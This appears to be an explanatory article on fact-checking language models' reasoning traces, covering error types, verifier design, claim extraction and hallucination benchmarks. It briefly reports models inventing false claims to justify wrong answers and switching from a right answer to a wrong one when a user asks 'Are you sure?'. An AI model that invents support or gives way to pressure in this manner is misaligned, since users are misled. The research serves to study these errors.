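# Fact-checking the reasoning of language models with external verifiers

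## What does it mean to fact-check a model's reasoning?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their working before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Fact-checking a trace means testing the statements in it against evidence or against each other, rather than only checking the final answer. A verifier is a system that does this testing. It is external if it is separate from the model that wrote the trace, or if it uses documents or tools that the model did not supply. Asking the same model to check its own trace is self-verification.

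A trace consists of steps. A step is usually a sentence, and it states a fact, draws an inference, or does both. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for scoring traces, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out that simple rules such as splitting at sentence ends can produce steps of uneven size. One step may therefore contain several claims, where a claim is a single statement that a checker can test by itself.

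Writing a trace tends to improve the answer, partly because of how models compute. To produce one token, the model runs its input through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through these layers cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. A trace gets around this limit by letting the model write down a partial result and use it as input to later passes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the trace in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a form of working memory. Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write a long trace before answering. That training mostly rewards a good final answer and does not directly reward the model for making each written step true.

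A reasoning trace helps a model even with questions that ask for a single fact and need no chain of deductions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced a model's trace with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and the model still answered better than it did with no trace. Extra computation explains that part of the gain. Much of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote in its trace, which made the right answer easier to retrieve. The model generates these facts itself, and some of them are invented.

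### Texas and California

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) includes a trace about which state has the bigger population. In short, it reads: "Texas has 39.53m people; California has 39.24m; so Texas is bigger." The inference is valid, since 39.53 is more than 39.24, but the Texas figure is false. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Vintage 2021 Population Estimates Available for the Nation* (2021) put California at 39,237,836 and Texas at 29,527,941. The trace's California figure is correct to two decimal places, while its Texas figure is ten million too high because the first digit is wrong.

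Anyone who knows the answer can see that "Texas" is wrong, but it is harder to see what to fix, because different traces can end in the same wrong answer. In the original trace, the fix is to look up the population of Texas. If the model had instead written "Texas has 29.53m people; California has 39.24m; so Texas is bigger", looking up the figures again wouldn't help, because both are correct and the error is in the comparison. Real cases are often subtler. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a collection of traces with a label on every step, quotes a model that started from a passage about "almost all" advances in genetic research and drew a conclusion about every advance.

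The answer can also contradict the trace: "Texas has 29.53m people; California has 39.24m; so California is bigger. Answer: Texas." Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) recorded this repeatedly in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. In one case, the model Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C on an anatomy question. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model wrote a new trace that again arrived at C, but then answered D. The researchers asked the model 700 general-knowledge questions and kept challenging its answers. When it first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the trace still ended on the right one about half the time. Fixing this kind of error requires changing only the final answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, make the general point that final-answer accuracy is not enough to determine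 which repair is needed.

An error in one step can also make later steps wrong. Suppose a model writes a longer trace: "Texas has 39.53m people; Texas covers 261,268 square miles; so about 151 people live on each square mile." The area and the division are right, but the population is wrong, and so is the resulting density. The true density in 2021 was about 113. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls the last step an accumulation error, which is a step that is valid in isolation but rests on an earlier wrong premise. Correcting only the population would leave the density wrong.

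A model can also start from a wrong conclusion and invent support for it, as in "Texas is bigger, because it has 39.53m people." *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. Yet they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that a false step doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact.

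An answer check can't catch a false step that leads to a right answer, as in "Texas has 19.53m people; California has 39.24m; so California is bigger", where the Texas figure is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a genuine error in the working. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still ended in the right answer, but they had filled their test set with traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so this figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

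The count of 24 doesn't show how much such errors matter, because Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false step in a solution whether or not the answer depended on it. The figure of 19.53m doesn't change the result of the comparison, because it is below 39.24m, as the correct value is. But the error can do harm if someone copies the figure into a report, or if an AI agent stores its reasoning in memory and uses it in a later task. Yu and colleagues discuss errors that spread through an agent's memory at length.

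### Facts and inferences need different checks

"Texas has 39.53m people" makes a claim about the world that can only be checked against something outside the trace. Jacovi and colleagues call this an attribution step. To check it, the checker finds a passage and determines whether it entails the claim, that is, whether the claim must be true if the passage is. "So Texas is bigger" is a logical step. To check it, the checker takes the stated facts as true and determines whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The inference in the original trace therefore counts as correct, although its conclusion is false, and the error is assigned to the step that introduced it.

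Many sentences both state a fact and draw an inference, for example "With its 39.53m people, Texas is bigger than California." Jacovi and colleagues had annotators judge each part on the assumption that the other was correct.

The same false sentence can fail either check, depending on where it came from. Lee and Hockenmaier use the step "Albert Einstein died in 1965", when he in fact died in 1955. If the text supplied with the question gives 1955, the step contradicts that text. If the earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, the error is in the addition.

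The most common kind of error depends heavily on the task. Pham and colleagues used two sets of multi-hop questions, which require joining facts from several passages, and two sets of logic exam questions. Mishandled evidence made up at least 97% of the errors in the multi-hop sets, while faulty reasoning made up at least 98% in the exam sets. Jacovi and colleagues studied traces that answered open questions about the world. They found that 77.3% of the traces had a step that the retrieved evidence did not fully support, while 18.5% had an illogical step. Those traces came from GPT-3 and its contemporaries, so the gap between the two figures is now more informative than their size.

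### Factuality, grounding and process faithfulness

A step that is "not fully supported" may still be true. Jacovi and colleagues checked by hand 40 steps for which their search of Wikipedia had found no support, and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For most of the true steps, the search had returned relevant passages, but connecting them to the claim required some further knowledge or reasoning.

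A checker must distinguish factuality, which is whether a claim is true, from grounding, which is whether the supplied or retrieved evidence supports it. Pham and colleagues describe a claim that is true but not grounded. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, was asked for the main airport of the city where a certain footballer's team is based, and was supposed to work from a handful of passages. It wrote that the club's home, Bromma, is a district of Stockholm. That is correct and led to the correct airport, but no passage contained it, and the annotators marked the step as a fault.

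A claim can also be grounded but false when its source is out of date. The 2021 press release fully supports the claim "Texas has 29.53m people", but the U.S. Census Bureau estimate for July 2025 is 31,709,821. A model that gives the old figure as the current one is therefore too low by more than two million, even though its claim is grounded.

A claim also needs enough context to be clearly true or false. Without the rest of its trace, "Texas is bigger" doesn't specify the measure or the other state. It is true if it compares land area with California's (261,268 square miles to 155,858).

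How to treat missing evidence depends on the task. If an answer has to be based on a given document, any claim the document doesn't support fails the check. Yu and colleagues stress that when an open search finds no source for a claim, the claim is unknown and should count as neither false nor passed.

Process faithfulness, which is distinct from both, is whether the written trace reflects what determined the answer. Suppose a model gives the correct population of each state, cites the census and concludes that California is bigger, but would have answered "California" whatever figures it had written, because its training had already fixed that answer. Every claim in the trace is true and grounded, but the trace is not the reason for the answer. The original example may well be the opposite case. If the false figure of 39.53m did produce the answer "Texas", the trace is faithful to the process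 but factually wrong. Looking up populations cannot show whether a trace is faithful. That requires experiments that alter the trace, or what goes into it, and record whether the answer changes.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes this harder. Lee and Hockenmaier found "faithfulness" used both for consistency with the source and for accuracy about the model's internal process, and Pham and colleagues use "context faithfulness" for grounding applied to each step. "Hallucination" also has more than one meaning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, and separates intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Other researchers reserve the word for statements that the source does not support. Yu and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover both uses, as generated content that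 lacks support under whatever frame of reference the task sets, whether that is the facts of the world or a set of documents. By that definition, the 39.53m figure is a hallucination in either frame, while the sentence about Bromma is one only when the passages are the frame of reference.

### The verifier as a function

Jacovi and colleagues give the task a compact form. Let *q* be the question, *e* the evidence, and *r* the trace, a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. A verifier is a function

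V(q, r, e) → [0, 1]

whose value is a score for the correctness of the trace as an answer to the question. Finding the evidence is a separate job, done before V runs. The same trace can therefore get different scores from the same verifier: "Texas has 29.53m people" should pass if *e* is the 2021 press release and the question concerns that year, and fail if both concern 2025.

The function can also take one step at a time. It then scores sᵢ in the light of the question, the evidence and the steps before it, and gives a verdict vᵢ. If each verdict is either 0 or 1, and a trace is correct only when every step is, then the verdict on the whole trace is the product

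v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ.

For the original example, the product is 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. A verifier that scored the whole trace should also give 0, but the step verdicts also show which step is wrong.

This strictness can cause a verifier to reject many correct traces. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless ten-step trace passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Yeadon and colleagues reported their step-by-step condition separately from the others, partly because its false alarms accumulate as traces get longer.

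All of this assumes that the verifier can see *r*. Some providers disclose the full trace, some a summary and some nothing. If the verifier gets a summary, it can check the claims included there. If it gets nothing, it can still test the answer against outside evidence, but it cannot find the step that went wrong.

### What the verdicts are for

The most direct use of the scores comes after the model has finished. If "Texas has 39.53m people" gets a low score, the system can search for the correct figure, insert it and rewrite whatever depended on the old one. It can instead have the model answer the same question several times and keep the trace with the best score, a method known as best-of-N.

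A verifier can also run while the model is still writing the trace. If it rejects the first sentence about Texas, the model can replace that sentence before using it in a comparison, or the system can drop that line of reasoning and continue from another. But the verifier then has to judge each step before the model writes the next one, and may interrupt a model that was about to correct itself.

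Developers can also use verdicts as a reward in training, which changes the model. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it would give full marks to the trace that gets Texas's population wrong, at 19.53m, but correctly concludes that California's is larger. A process reward model scores each step, and should mark two of that trace's three steps as correct. Pham and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding the reward for the final answer to the share of steps that a small verifier judged faithful to the supplied text.

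Finally, a system can withhold an answer when the verdict is poor. Two quantities describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 3 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. Selective risk means little without coverage, since a system can look reliable by declining to answer almost everything.

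## How often do reasoning traces contain false claims, and do these spoil the answer?

Checking every claim in a trace is worthwhile only if false claims are common and lead to wrong answers. They are common in some fields. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) found that about 31% of exactly correct responses to chemistry problems had a fabricated claim in the trace. Tests of GraphRail, a verifier for reasoning traces, also found that correct answers often rest on ungrounded steps. But the chemistry study found little connection between fabricated claims and wrong answers, since most of the wrong responses had traces with no detected fabrication.

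### Traces with and without a false fact

The connection looks stronger for questions that ask for a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues tested such questions on Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, three models from 2025 that can answer with or without a trace, so they could compare the two modes without changing the model's stored knowledge. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions with carefully checked answers, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", and gave the models no access to search. All three models did better with a trace, and the advantage often grew when the researchers sampled many answers and checked whether at least one was right.

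To check for false facts, the researchers took 100 traces per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash. A language model listed the facts stated in each trace, and further passes removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. Without the second filter, a trace that stated a wrong answer would count as containing a false fact, which would inflate the link between false facts and wrong answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash then checked each remaining fact in a separate call with web search. The researchers discarded traces that stated no facts or whose facts the checker could not settle. They called a trace clean if all its facts passed, and hallucinated if at least one failed.

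On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to the right answer, against 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

These figures pool the traces from all questions, which can make false facts look more harmful than they are. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 80% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time, whether or not the trace contains a false fact. If 90 of 100 traces are free of false facts on the easy question, but only 10 of 100 on the hard one, then 73% of all traces without false facts end in the right answer, against 17% of traces with them. The gap in this example arises because false facts are more common on the hard question, even though they do no harm.

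Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces of the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

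False facts still go together with wrong answers when the question is the same, but the gap is much smaller. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.86, a success rate of 71.1% after clean traces would correspond to about 61% after hallucinated ones, rather than 32.2%. The true gap may be smaller still, because a point can rest on as few as ten clean traces, and the resulting noise in its position flattens a fitted line even if the true slope is 1.

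The labels are also less certain than they look. The checker was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, but about half of the unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined by hand were true. Gekhman and colleagues reviewed ten facts marked correct and ten marked incorrect, and agreed with the checker on all twenty. However, agreement on ten facts marked incorrect is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% among all facts with that label.

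Yu and colleagues add that the model produced these false facts without anyone inserting them. Uncertainty on a particular run may lead the model both to invent a fact and to get the answer wrong, without the invented fact causing the wrong answer.

### What a trace adds besides its content

A false claim need not spoil the answer, partly because some of a trace's benefit doesn't depend on its content. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's trace with "Let me think" repeated as filler, its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 0.262, compared with 0.206 without a trace. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 0.457 to 0.554. For example, the model without a trace answered that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, but with the filler it gave the correct year, 2018. Writing "Let me think" only once didn't correct this answer and helped less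 overall, so the gain came from the filler's length and not just from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens and then lowered accuracy.

The model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its real traces, on slightly smaller sets of questions. Filler therefore produced most of the gain when the model had only one try.

The facts in a trace help too. Without a trace, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings in its trace and answered correctly. The researchers then turned reasoning off and supplied the facts from that trace, except the one that gave away the answer, and the model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Invented facts could damage this part of the benefit.

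The researchers also simulated a system that samples many traces and answers only from the good ones. For each question they computed the chance of a right answer under three rules:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The strictest rule raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on the first set and 2.9 on the second (12.2% and 5.1% in relative terms). Much of that gain came from dropping traces that stated no facts. Requiring the facts to be true added only 1.1 points on the first set and 1.4 on the second. Question difficulty can't inflate these numbers, because each rule chooses among traces for the same question. However, the simulation left out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second where at least one rule had no traces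 to choose from, and a real system would need compute to sample and check the traces.

### How false claims spread through a long trace

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed false claims through traces that averaged more than a thousand tokens. The researchers questioned DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, about the public documents that define internet standards. These documents settle whether a claim about a standard is true. One group had 439 questions about simple facts, such as publication dates, that the model consistently got wrong. A second had 500 questions that it consistently got right. A third had 484 questions, each containing three planted falsehoods, and the model usually failed to correct all three.

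Traces that ended in right answers averaged 0.25 false claims out of about 37. Those that ended in wrong answers to simple questions averaged 6.7 out of 53, and those with planted falsehoods averaged 7.0 out of 39. Because the researchers sorted the questions by outcome, these figures describe failed traces but can't be used to estimate how often traces fail.

The model adopted about 26% of the planted falsehoods and corrected or rejected the rest, but it also produced more than five false claims of its own per trace. In some cases it identified a planted error and then invented further facts that fitted the question's false premise. It fully corrected the planted falsehoods in all five sampled answers for only 92 of the 863 questions that contained them.

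Going back over earlier claims did not reliably help either. Traces that got simple facts wrong had about twice as many passages revisiting earlier claims as traces that led to right answers, and more than twice as many words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection can strengthen a false claim. Their case studies show this, but the counts are weak evidence. The control questions asked why something was so, while the failed ones asked for dates and similar details, so the two groups would probably have produced different traces anyway. A model may also hesitate more because it doesn't know a date, without the hesitation making its answer worse.

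Their editing experiment is more informative because it changed the traces directly. The researchers corrected hallucinated traces at one of three points and let the model continue. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but the hallucination was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Edits near the start had more effect than later ones. In one example, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim that depended on the original error, but other errors remained and the answer was still wrong. Yu and colleagues caution that the two percentages come from different aggregates, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the chance of recovery after an accepted edit.

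Lu and colleagues also inserted errors into traces that had led to correct answers. Some errors carried through to the answer, but the model dropped others and gave nearly the same answer as before.

Most errors in long traces seem not to be used in reaching the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps of a trace serve as premises for later ones. In traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model, more than 80% of the faulty steps did not serve as a premise for the final answer. Two annotator models produced almost the same figure when they drew the maps, 89.3% and 89.7%. The question format also matters. On a multiple-choice science question, a model can write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still choose the right option. A verifier that rejects a trace for any false step will therefore reject many traces with correct answers. But the maps are based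 on the written text, and a step that the text never refers back to may still have influenced the model.

### What current hallucination rates count

Most published hallucination rates for newer models are for final answers. Measuring a rate for traces requires a checker that can report no errors, and some checks don't allow this. For example, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) asks the checking model for exactly three false facts per trace on one set of trivia questions, which produces examples of false facts but can't show how common they are.

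Even for answers, the rates are hard to compare. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, OpenAI briefly changed these figures in the announcement to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the originals. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to her magazine, Fortune, that OpenAI's technical documentation barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions.

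A better documented test comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

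The rate thus measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often it is wrong overall. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, have the lowest rate at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to get 21% right, its hallucination rate would be over 50%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it often declines to answer. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

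How often a model declines to answer can also change between versions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Other tests vary how much a model reasons. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses questions about an artificial grid world, so the correct answers are certain. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of them both with reasoning off and at its high reasoning setting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at the maximum setting. Rates barely changed in most categories, but Claude's rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

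*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested how models handle prompts about things that do not exist. Reasoning models were better at declining when asked whether the thing existed, but they hallucinated more on other types of prompt. However, more reasoning did not make this worse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one.

### Does reasoning training make models less factual?

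The way developers train reasoning models may make them hallucinate more than other models, even if letting a given model think for longer does no harm. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a debate over whether this holds for models that went through a complete course of training.

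A complete course of training for a reasoning model consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good results. Yu and colleagues discuss a 2025 comparison by Yao and colleagues of twelve reasoning models, each paired with a counterpart. All four models that had gone through both stages did better than their counterparts on two sets of factual questions. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on one of the sets, TriviaQA. This suggests that how a model is trained matters more than reasoning itself. But the models' training also differed in data, rewards and optimization methods, so the comparison can't establish which difference was responsible.

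Yu and colleagues set out what a convincing comparison would need. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability that some intervention causes, and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher values being better for both. The intervention involves a trade-off if

ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF,

where δR and δF are the smallest changes worth counting, fixed before the test. The comparison must also isolate the intervention. An experiment on thinking time has to use the same trained model throughout, and an experiment on training has to start from the same base model and change nothing else that matters. Both versions must answer the same questions and face the same graders.

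They examined 58 sources and found none that met this standard, even when they relaxed the rules about margins and statistical uncertainty. Several candidates measured only half of what was needed. For example, comparisons of thinking budgets recorded how many tokens a model used, which doesn't measure how well it reasoned.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions that a model answers correctly without thinking but gets wrong after writing a trace. Thinking does real harm on those questions. But Yu and colleagues note that thinking also corrected wrong answers, with a gain overall, and that the thinking and non-thinking modes used different prompts and sampling settings.

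*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) comes closest to showing a direct trade-off. In its tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to recommend computer science articles that met strict conditions. Without reasoning, the models broke the conditions in 66–75% of cases but kept the facts about the articles accurate. With reasoning, they broke them in only 13–26% of cases, but they more often altered known facts to fit the conditions or made up articles entirely. However, meeting the conditions is not an independent measure of reasoning ability, because a model can meet a condition by changing a fact, and the same false statement then counts as both a met condition and a factual error.

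The lack of a qualifying study doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. If most studies change several things at once, there could be a real trade-off that none of them can isolate. An apparent trade-off could also come from something else, such as a reward that makes the model guess more often. To find out, researchers could train copies of one base model with different rewards, keeping the data and the amount of training the same, and test all the copies on the same reasoning problems and factual questions. They would also need to count refusals, because a copy that attempts more questions can give more wrong answers even if its factual knowledge is no worse.

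## How is a trace broken into claims and checked against sources?

A checker that tests the facts in a trace usually works in eight stages. It divides the trace into steps, drops those with nothing to check, splits the rest into claims, and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself. Then it writes search queries, retrieves passages, judges whether they support or contradict each claim, and combines the verdicts. A language model does most of this work, so every stage can add errors.

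The trace about Texas and California is too short to show most of these errors. Suppose the model had written a longer version, closer to the usual style of a reasoning model:

"Let me compare the two states. Texas has maybe 25m people. No, in 2021 it had 39.53m, and it covers 261,268 square miles. California had 39.24m. So Texas is bigger."

### From sentences to claims

Dividing this trace at sentence ends gives five steps. The first, "Let me compare the two states", makes no claim about the world. Such sentences are common. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) divided 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, of which only 1,171 had anything to check. Without a filter, a checker may produce claims even from sentences with nothing to check. *Loki* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source fact-checking tool whose instructions call for at least one claim from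 every sentence. Loki therefore needs a later stage that discards opinions and vague claims, such as that a university has a "vast" campus.

A filter can also discard too much. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a tool that removes the uncheckable part of a sentence and keeps the rest. But when Claimify finds an ambiguity that the context can't resolve, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear claims in it.

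The second step, "Texas has maybe 25m people", contains a figure, so it should pass the filter. If the checker then ignores the "maybe", it will mark the claim as false, although the model dropped the guess in its next sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns of a similar problem in finished answers, where treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can penalize a model unfairly. But skipping every tentative statement isn't safe either. Chen and colleagues show a DeepSeek-R1 trace for a question about baseball in which the model first gave some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure" and later used them as established facts. The checker therefore has to find out whether later steps rely on the guess.

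The third step makes two claims, one about Texas's population and one about its area. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If the checker doesn't split the Texas sentence, it may find a page that confirms the area and pass the false population too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error.

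It is not obvious when to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides naturally into one claim per state. But a checker could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". Very small claims also lose context, which *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats as the main risk of splitting.

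The next stage restores each claim's missing context. "It had 39.53m" becomes "Texas had 39.53m people in 2021". If the checker replaces "it" with "California" instead, the correct statement about area becomes false. "California had 39.24m" needs a unit and a year from the previous sentence. Without the year, the search may return an estimate for another year, and a correct figure will fail the check.

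Language models make few gross errors when extracting claims, at least from finished answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the original text, and 13 needed surrounding context to make sense. Traces are probably harder to break into claims, because the model often changes direction partway through.

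A claim can also seem complete but lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject an accurate sentence. To test for missing context, they check each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored, using a separate search each time. If the verdict changes, the extracted claim left out important context.

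Once the checker has set aside the discarded guess, three claims remain:

- Texas had 39.53m people in 2021.
- Texas covers 261,268 square miles.
- California had 39.24m people in 2021.

The conclusion, "So Texas is bigger", goes to a logic check instead.

### From claims to verdicts

The simplest search query is the claim itself, but Loki's developers warn that searching for a false claim can return misleading results. A query such as "Texas population 2021" avoids this because it leaves out the figure being checked. Loki generates three queries for each claim. If the search engine returns a direct answer, Loki uses it as the main evidence. Otherwise, it keeps the top five results.

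Some of those results may cover the wrong year. If the search returns only the 2025 estimate for Texas, the checker still correctly rejects the claim of 39.53m, but a system that used that estimate to repair the trace would insert the wrong year's figure. A checker that finds only the 2021 press release may also reject a correct 2025 figure.

The checker then compares each claim with the passages. The 2021 census release contradicts the first claim, and it supports the third if the checker allows for rounding, which not every checker does. The checker in *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) misjudged the claim that Jupiter has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter because some sources gave 1.33 and others 1.326. In another case from the paper, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, even though it explained that a man in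 San Francisco had created the cookie.

Splitting helps only if these later stages work. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested claims that people had divided into parts and matched with evidence. Splitting improved the verdicts when each part had its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. With coarser evidence or unreliable verdicts on the parts, splitting either didn't change the final verdicts or made them worse.

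### Checkers built for finished answers

Most of these stages come from systems that researchers built to check finished answers. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure how accurate a model's long answers are. It divides an answer *y* into a set *A* of atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and computes

f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) ÷ (number of facts in A).

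A model's score is the average over the questions it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The researchers chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because they roughly meet these conditions. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

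People did that first round of checking, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The researchers then automated it, and their scores came within two percentage points of the human ones when they used the best version for each model. These scores are averages, so wrongly passed facts can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. They are accurate enough for ranking models, but repairing a trace requires the right verdict on each claim, and the researchers acknowledge that their automated version is less dependable on individual claims.

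FActScore also depends on a single Wikipedia page for each person. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people check 786 facts from biographies using the whole internet, and FActScore's verdicts matched theirs on only 69.97%. Another weakness is that FActScore tries to check everything in the text. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that a source could plausibly confirm or refute, so it works beyond biographies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor.

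FacTool, also from 2023, chooses a tool for each type of claim. It uses web search for general knowledge, Python for arithmetic and code, and Google Scholar for citations. The benefit was largest for citations, which a language model can easily make up but are easy to check in a database. Chern and colleagues measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that were true with the share of true claims that were accepted. With GPT-4, FacTool scored 95.24 out of 100 on citations, while GPT-4 relying on its own judgment without tools scored 36.71.

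On general knowledge, FacTool scored 89.09 and GPT-4 alone scored 86.61. Because 177 of the 233 claims in that test were true, a checker that passed every claim would have scored 86, as the comparison table for Loki shows. In the same table, FacTool with the newer GPT-4o scored 56 at identifying the false claims, and Loki scored 60.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced the single Wikipedia page with Google search results. It also added steps to rewrite each fact so that it stands alone and to remove irrelevant facts. By default, it runs five searches per fact. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, it agreed with people on 84.48% of the facts, but took almost 29 minutes and cost about $0.49 per answer.

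Zhao and colleagues then built a cheaper checker, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each fact that Wikipedia doesn't support. BAFE agreed with people on 89.31% of the facts, took about seven minutes, and cost $0.07. They suggest that it did better with fewer searches because extra searches mostly returned duplicates and search snippets often lacked context that a full page would have provided. BAFE's own developers ran this test on one kind of text, but the result suggests that the choice of source matters more than the number of searches.

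The judging stage can take a lot of computation, since checking the 26 to 41 facts in one short biography against five documents each requires 130 to 205 comparisons. *MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models to do this judging, using examples that GPT-4 helped to write. In one type of example, GPT-4 writes a document in which every fact in a claim follows only from two sentences taken together. It then writes a second version that omits one of those sentences and so no longer supports the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to combine information instead of looking for matching words.

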